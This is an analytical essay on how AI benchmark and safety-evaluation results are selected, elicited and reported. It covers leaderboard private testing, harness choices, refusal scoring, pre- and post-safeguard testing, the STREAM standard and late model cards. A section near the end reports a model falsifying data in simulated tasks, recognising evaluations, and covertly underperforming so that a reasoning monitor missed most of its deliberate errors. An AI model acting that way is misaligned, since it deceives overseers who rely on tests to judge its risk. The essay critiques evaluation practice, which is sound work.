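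Private testing also gives companies more data, because a company sees the visitor's request in each contest its model enters and can use these requests to train later models. In the researchers' own experiment, testing three variants instead of one raised the share of requests they could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. The organisers also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of contests, and Reka's in no more than 3.3%. The organisers had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Overall, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

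To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained models with different amounts of it, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising its share of the training mixture from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. This supports the worry about choosing a model by its Arena score, since some of what wins votes there doesn't carry over to other work.

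### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, and it is right that a 17-point gap between them is unremarkable. The intervals were roughly 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error s is about 10, and two identical copies will often differ by 15 points. But this doesn't answer the complaint about selection. Because scores vary by chance, a company that can test two equally good models and keep the better score gains about 6 points on average.

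The argument is weaker for the two different versions of the larger model. Their intervals also overlap, but the 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error of about 17, so the difference is probably real.

LMArena's best objection is that the simulation's 100-point gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in. The noise-only formula gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, s is about 6 points, so the expected gain is 2.25 × 6, or about 14 points.

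The two sides are mostly calculating different things. For 20 variants to produce a lead of 50 points, their measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27. Voting noise of 6 to 10 points is too small to explain that, so most of the simulated spread, and most of the lead, must come from real differences between the models. LMArena's figure of 11 points counts only the part due to luck. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, which is reasonable as long as the company releases that model and the votes reflect what users need elsewhere. The complaint about fairness still holds, because a company that submits one variant has to choose it without the same information.

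LMArena replied to the charge of favouritism that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the claim of secret privilege, but a policy open to everyone can still mainly benefit companies that know about it and have many variants to submit. More importantly, LMArena confirmed that it publishes results only for publicly available models, which makes selection possible because the scores of abandoned variants stay private.

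LMArena and the published paper give similar figures for open models' share of the data. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%. LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, which is a sensible reason for the unequal data but doesn't remove the inequality. LMArena was also right that an improvement on ArenaHard, which is judged by a language model, isn't the same as an improvement on the Arena.

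Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would do more than the limit, because the best of three scores is still too high by 0.85s.

LMArena announced milder changes. It would state that all providers may test multiple variants, and it would mark retired models as retired. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release. These new votes are a good remedy because they did not influence which variant the company chose. But if LMArena pools them with 2,000 votes from before the release, about half the exaggeration remains when it removes the label. A company that tests exactly ten variants gets no label, though its best score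 is on average 1.5s too high.

### When a favourable setup is fair

When a lab tests private variants, readers never see the discarded scores. OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a harder case, because both scores are public. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The choice of setup also changes which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 is first in the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, where Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and the figures for several models match their adapted runs.

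The difference is in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. The adapted version keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

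ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. The 96.7% came from the lowest setting, "none", so better memory raised the score more than extra reasoning did at any level tested. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

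OpenAI has a good case that the higher number is fair. It uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and other developers can switch them on. A test that keeps erasing the model's reasoning is of little use to someone who wants to know what the model can do for a customer. A standard harness may not be neutral either. The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

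ARC Prize instead wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions and see whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. It expects a future artificial general intelligence to be able to do this. A company that cares about the same things can't dismiss the 70.3% as a mistake in the setup.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reported. He accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, provided the company reports the settings and the cost. An earlier experiment showed how much a score can depend on the work of the people who wrote the harness. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

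GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is a fair measure of ability under Chollet's rule, because memory that works across all the games and in ordinary products is part of what OpenAI sells. It would be cherry-picking to conclude from the 100% and Fable 5.2's 81.2% that OpenAI's model is better, because comparing rivals requires either the same setup for both or each company's best setup. The same applies to claims about progress since an earlier model. It would also be cherry-picking if OpenAI had tried dozens of setups and published the best result without saying so. Nothing suggests that it did, but readers could rule this out only if OpenAI had recorded its choice of setup beforehand.

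Disclosing the test setup helps less when the score appears without it. OpenAI opened its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement by stating that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the harness. It had also picked the best of the six adapted runs. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the result at maximum effort. Picking the best run raised the score by less than two points over the six-run average of 98.3%, while the choice of harness added 37 points.

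Small choices like this matter more when several models are close to the maximum. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better at high effort than at maximum effort, which may just be luck. GPT-6.2's 2.3-point lead over Fable 5.2 on the adapted setup is therefore weak evidence that it is the better player.

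## How a low danger score can mislead

When a model gets a surprisingly low score on a programming benchmark, its developer looks for a cause, such as a missing tool or answers in a format that the grading software couldn't read. Staff fix the problem and run the test again, because a high score helps to sell the model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the incentive is usually the opposite. A low score lets the developer release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards, so the company has no commercial reason to check whether a missing tool caused the score.

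A low danger score can mislead even without cherry-picking. A developer can understate the score just by ending its attempts to draw out the dangerous capability too early, and staff may do that only because the launch is next week. Exaggerating a programming score by selection takes more work, because the developer has to run extra tests and discard some of them.

But some high danger scores are good for business. OpenAI said on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later OpenAI launch post, has a section on cybersecurity capabilities between its sections on cleaner code and safety.

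In Astra's system card, OpenAI warned that the model's 100% score may be too high. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled in the same software. Customers pay for hacking ability because it helps them find their own flaws, so a developer has a reason to test it hard. Fewer customers pay for skill at troubleshooting virus experiments, so weak testing effort is probably the bigger worry there.

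### How effort changes a score

The number of attempts is the part of elicitation whose effect is easiest to calculate. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten in a row, and so about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
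|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | almost 100% |

Repeated attempts help only an attacker who can recognise success, which is easier in hacking than in biology. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked, and another attempt takes only computing time. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong, and ten conflicting sets are little help to a person who can't tell which is right. Single-attempt scores therefore understate the danger from hacking more than the danger from biology.

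Real attempts are only partly independent, but the gap between a model's average success rate and its chance of succeeding at least once can still be large. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten at least once, with an average of 27%.

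A model can also score low because the test ended too soon. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, gave it up to 64 helper agents, and offered no advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. If the experts had stopped the test after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

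Testers also have to decide how to count refusals, and the choice can move a score across a threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63%, or 38 right answers. OpenAI also published a score that counts every refusal as a right answer. That score was 90%, or 54 out of 60, which implies that Astra declined 16 questions. Of the two published scores, only the second is above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, which is what the experts' consensus answers scored. If testers left out the refused questions, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI describes the 90% figure as a conservative upper bound, which is fair, since Astra would probably have got some of the 16 wrong.

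### What zero successes can show

Testers sometimes report that a model failed every attempt, such as 20 out of 20. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only success rates above about 14%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

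| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Irregular also gave Astra seven "Elite" challenges, and the model solved none of them. If those seven are typical, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of Elite challenges.

The calculation accounts only for failures due to chance. If the model lacked a tool it needed in all 20 attempts, the calculation puts no limit on how often it would succeed with that tool.

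A zero can also come from the format of the test. OpenAI is retiring a test of whether models can tell which of five candidate proteins will bind to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on it, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Exactly one of the five always binds, but OpenAI didn't tell the models this. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%, so Astra's zero is hard to attribute to ignorance of biology. OpenAI found that some earlier snapshots had used a label in the test software, which included the phrase "single_true", to infer that exactly one protein binds.

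### Results before and after safeguards

Even a careful test measures only the version of the model that the testers used. In a March 2025 position paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, four researchers at the research organisation FAR.AI argued that developers should publish results for the model both with and without safeguards.

They reviewed what companies had disclosed about the models of the time and found that OpenAI, in its card for o1, came closest to doing this. Google reported results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place, and said that the model refused more often than earlier ones but not how often. Customers could train Gemini 1.5 further on data of their choice, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining "low", and published no such results for the version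 it sold. Meta's disclosure about biological and chemical weapons was one sentence that didn't make clear which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested. Alibaba published a brief check of refusals, and DeepSeek's card for its V3 model had no safety evaluation at all. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with safeguards.

The researchers then ran a small case study on four models that their developers have long since replaced. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from a set called WMDP. These questions test knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To check the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. An automatic grader judged whether each model complied.

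| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o complied several times as often as o1, but the two would look equally worrying to someone who saw only their accuracy scores. The compliance rates alone would make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and wouldn't show how much more a person could get from o1 by stealing a copy or talking it out of refusing.

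The right response to the scores depends on how much ability is too much. If 60% accuracy is unacceptable, the researchers concluded, OpenAI would need better safeguards before releasing GPT-4o in any form. OpenAI might safely sell access to o1 as long as it kept the model itself secure, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even if anyone could download them. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four might be fit for release, but GPT-4o's compliance rate would still be a reason to worry about OpenAI's next model.

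The study used only 39 requests. A compliance rate of 10–15% means that a model answered four to six of them, so the study can't rank the three more cautious models. The requests were also plain, whereas a determined attacker would try to trick the model. But the argument depends only on whether ability and refusals can vary separately, and the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is good evidence that they can.

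The FAR.AI researchers also considered the objection that one convincing argument for safety is enough. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, its refusals hardly matter. The researchers replied that companies should still test the safeguards, because the next model may have the ability. That is a good reason to run the test, but a weak reason to delay a harmless model. The objection is much weaker when the argument for safety rests on refusals, since they are reassuring only as long as nobody gets round them.

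By late 2026, the best reports show how a model performs both with and without safeguards. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested one snapshot of GPT-6.2 Astra under several safeguard configurations (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One task was to get DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. With no biological safeguards, the model scored 69.8%, so it clearly had some ability. With the full production safeguards, it refused every request.

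When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that block dangerous requests, leaving only the model's own training, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, with its filters on, it would have seen perfect refusals both times, even though anyone who got past the early variant's filters would have met almost no further resistance.

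### Whether the results support the safety claims

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that developers' evaluation reports mostly fail to support their claims that their models are safe.

Many of the published results look strong. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully. Its Deep Research model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI decided that this wasn't high enough to indicate danger.

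Such conclusions could be right, but the companies mostly didn't explain them or say what result would have changed their minds. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its biology tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which wasn't very reassuring because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous.

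Stein-Perlman added that the models were more capable than their scores suggested. On a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in an earlier one by METR. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain the gap. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Outsiders usually can't see enough of the method to make such corrections themselves.

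Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking these examples because the public information was too sparse for a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can change a score enormously, but not how often elicitation is poor. The models may well have been safe, but the reports gave readers little reason to think so.

One reply is that companies set their thresholds cautiously, so a model can cross one without being dangerous. OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile of human experts on several biology tests. GPT-6 Astra beat three of the four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as "High" risk as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The reply holds for Astra, because OpenAI acted on the result, but not for o3, which reached expert level on the tests without getting the higher rating.

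Companies can also reply that they have evidence they can't safely publish. OpenAI, for example, withheld the attack scenarios behind its biological safeguards and showed them to selected outsiders. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the companies' reasoning or the scores that would change it, which Stein-Perlman was mainly asking for.

If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, so failing an easy test is enough to rule out that danger. Passing it proves very little, because the real task is much harder. OpenAI applies this reasoning to one of its newer tests, in which the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Designing a new pathogen is much more open-ended, so OpenAI takes Astra's low score, 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, as a sign of limited ability.

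o3's high scores don't necessarily mean that it was dangerous. But once a model passes the easy tests, those tests are no longer evidence of safety, and the company needs other evidence. Anthropic acknowledged this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, writing that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic left out that caveat when it reported on the Claude 4 models.

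Some of these complaints are now out of date, at least for OpenAI. Its Astra card gives an indicative threshold for each biology test and some account of where it came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used for each threshold decision from those included only for information. The browser test suggests that OpenAI's elicitation has improved too.

Other complaints about thresholds still hold. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI judged this to be below its indicative threshold for "High" ability in AI self-improvement, but didn't state the threshold in the text. OpenAI also acknowledges that thresholds for its newer biology tests are hard to set and that it expects to change them. A threshold that can change after the results come in is less reassuring than a fixed one. In its reasoning about Mythos 5.1 and novel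 weapons, Anthropic also left unclear what result would have crossed its threshold.

Anthropic still argues by comparison with earlier models. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier", and in July that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The July comparison is better than the one Stein-Perlman criticised, because Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low, but it depends on that rating being right. By September, Anthropic described the alignment risk of its latest models as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

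Developers now less often claim that their best models lack dangerous abilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biology and self-improvement. The case for releasing such a model depends on its safeguards, and the low number offered as reassurance is now the share of attacks that succeed.

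OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material such as web pages, but this rate can mislead because an attacker can try many times. If the attacks were independent, someone who tried a thousand of them would have an 88% chance of at least one success. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its jailbreak tests, which counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

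### When the model recognises the test

A low danger score is also reassuring only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence of what it will do when customers use it.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The true rate of awareness could be higher than 50.6%, because a model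 can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a second model that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can underperform covertly, not that it is inclined to. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model ever tried to do this.

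## What published model reports leave out

Readers could catch many of these problems if the developer published enough about each test. A reader who knows that a model had only one attempt at each task, or that refusals counted as wrong answers, can allow for that when interpreting the score. Model reports often leave such details out.

Every report leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. If a company never publishes its prompts, for example, readers know the prompts are missing, and the omission doesn't depend on how well the model did. But an omission can mislead readers who think the report is complete. It will also mislead readers if it depends on the result, as when a company publishes human experts' scores only when the experts beat the model. This is cherry-picking, but a reader with only one report can rarely distinguish it from an oversight.

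### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a model report should contain. It covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. They think much of it would also apply to hacking tests, but it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies.

They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing such reports. The three lead authors each expanded it, drawing on shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented. Five people also graded two real model reports with a near-final version, to test whether graders would reach similar conclusions. The final version has 28 criteria in six categories.

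| Category | Number of criteria | Example of what the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | A sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered, and how staff chose them if they used only part of the test |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model staff tested, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with a measure of uncertainty |
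| Baseline performance | 5 | How many human experts took the test, their qualifications and the time they had |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What result would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Graders apply most of the criteria separately to each test in the report. A test gets half a point on a criterion if the report contains a specified minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. For example, a 95% confidence interval earns half a point, and adding the number of runs earns the other half. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

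Several criteria require developers to disclose what they did not do. A developer that tested the model under only one set of conditions has to say so, and one that has no human scores for comparison has to explain why. This is clever because a developer that wanted to hide these gaps would have to lie, whereas the managers in Dye's model only have to stay silent.

Developers can still withhold dangerous details, such as ways around the safeguards. To keep their points, they must give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers then trust that party instead of the company, which is an improvement if it is competent and independent. Developers may also black out parts of the sample question.

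Under STREAM, the invented developer with the 100-question virology test would have to disclose that it tested an older, helpful-only copy, justify publishing the score of 59 instead of the 74, and state what would have changed its decision. But it could probably still leave out the uplift study it considered and dropped, because graders mark the tests in the report. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as outsiders could tell this from the report.

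Other templates are more general. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks and has also drafted a standard for documenting models and datasets. The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to state what decision a test is meant to inform. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) brings published results from many sources into one format, but deliberately leaves out judgements about whether a score is good enough for safety.

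### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, used it to grade some of the most detailed model reports of that spring. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three graded independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies' safety teams for comment.

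No report came close to full marks. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. (The totals vary because a multiple-choice test, for example, doesn't need criteria about graders.)

The companies had different gaps, though. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included. OpenAI explained clearly how it had turned another test from multiple-choice into open-ended questions. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one company had at least partly met the standard somewhere, so the companies could fill many of their gaps by copying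 each other.

Some of the missing details would change a reader's impression of the model. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had to pick every correct answer to a question while Gemini had to pick only one.

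The answer format matters for o3 too. OpenAI used the easier format and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggests that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. When SecureBio tested both models with the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI probably could not have warned readers about this, because SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out.

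None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of the elicitation, and no concrete description of evidence that would have overturned the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so generally that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning. The usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply to a single redacted question, and OpenAI had published one in 2024.

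The low marks are partly due to the standard, which was written with the shortcomings of recent reports in mind. The companies also hadn't seen it when they wrote these three reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the indicative thresholds in OpenAI's later Astra card are consistent with that.

### What the reported biology tests measured

A perfectly documented test can still measure the wrong thing. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examined the biology tests of eight companies. It counted as benchmarks only tests with fixed answers and automatic grading, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

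The percentages describe one report per company from spring 2025 and rest on very few tests (4 of 10, 2 of 4 and 4 of 5). They also depend on what counts as one test. Ho and Berg treated four parts of a benchmark called LAB-Bench as a single test. If they had counted the parts separately, Anthropic's share would have been 7 of 13, or 54%, rather than 4 of 10.

Outsiders can interpret benchmarks and compare them across companies more easily than other tests, so a high share of benchmarks isn't a fault in itself. But the three most common ones weren't equally informative. Ho and Berg thought most highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems whose answers shouldn't be on the internet. They compared many questions in WMDP, the set that the FAR.AI researchers used for chemistry, to a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models look for errors that the test's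 designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could just look up the correct protocol.

Ho and Berg could learn very little about most of the other tests. In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was apparently five times that, or 125%. Scores may have been able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to keep some details from attackers, but doubt that this explains such gaps.

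None of the tests involved real laboratory work. Sceptics argue that the main obstacles to making a biological weapon are hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which a question set can't measure. Ho and Berg suspected that the sceptics exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters, but agreed that answering them would take physical trials. They concluded that the tests weren't strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, but that nobody could rule this out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Opus 4 as a precaution.

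### Late and missing reports

Ho and Berg found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Other companies published theirs only after the public had started using the model.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on March 25, 2025. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that a six-page card appeared three weeks after the launch. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release. Google published this longer report in late June.

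Google's explanation is weak, because someone looking for help with a weapon can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, wrote on X that either Google hadn't finished its tests or it had a new policy of holding back results until the full release. Google's statements suggest it was a policy, but outsiders couldn't check. It would have helped if Google had reported how long staff had to consider the results before release, which is one of STREAM's criteria.

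In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, which would rule out the "experimental" exception. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This is a fair argument about ability, provided that the stronger models have good reports of their own, but it doesn't address safeguards, which FAR.AI researchers found to be much weaker in GPT-4o than in o1. Kahn and Nolan also pointed out that GPT-4o's safety results couldn't settle whether GPT-4.1 crossed a threshold, because OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as the more capable model.

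xAI probably left the most consequential gap when it launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a safety report. Elon Musk described the model at the launch as "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A week later xAI still hadn't published a report, and it didn't answer Nolan's questions about it for *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results.

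The available version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch, and reports alarming results. Without safeguards, Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test in its business version and 71% in its consumer version, compared with 22% for human experts. The true lead may be smaller, because xAI used only the questions without images and didn't specify the answer format. The easier format may have raised o3's score by 15 points. Still, xAI called biology its area of highest concern and added filters against biological weapons. It didn't say when it turned them on, so readers can't tell whether customers used Grok 4 without them at first.

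All three companies now publish more. Google says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has more information than its predecessors. In the same month, Google also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks such as weapons and hacking.

OpenAI no longer limits its reports to its strongest models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model Sol and two cheaper models, and it published another card, *GPT-5.6 August Update*, when it revised Sol and one of the cheaper models a month later. OpenAI treats all three models as "High" risk for both biology and hacking. Because a company's cheaper models can now reach its thresholds too, "not a frontier model" is a much worse reason for skipping a report than it was in 2025.

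xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has also changed its practice. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI lists at least five biology and chemistry tests, including the three benchmarks that Ho and Berg had found to be most common. It may still be publishing late. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 launched in July 2026 without a card. The report appeared on a little-known news site, so it is weak evidence, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* does now exist.

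The evidence about Chinese developers is older. Ho and Berg made their count in June 2025 and the Future of Life Institute reviewed DeepSeek R1 that November, so neither covers the models that Alibaba and DeepSeek released in 2026.

### What readers can infer from a detailed report

A company that publishes more detail is easier to criticise. Ho and Berg could puzzle over Anthropic's 125% only because Anthropic had published the baseline and the multiplier. They also found a probable mistake in the same report. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning models had more or less reached the top of the scale, when the best score so far was 44%. Nobody can find such errors in a report without numbers, so a long list of known faults in a company's tests doesn't mean its models are more dangerous than a rival's.

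Detail in a report is also some evidence that staff thought about how to run the test, but not that the model is safe. Readers still have to judge whether the results support the company's conclusion. In the Grok 4 model card, for example, xAI reported the model's virology scores and judged its overall risk to be low.

A missing detail is harder to interpret, but the company's other results can help. Google DeepMind left out human scores for all six of its tests, not just the three where Gemini beat the experts. The omission looks like a general practice, even though it made the model seem less capable than it was. xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without safety reports, so the lack of one for Grok 4 gave readers little reason to suspect an unusual result, although there was one.

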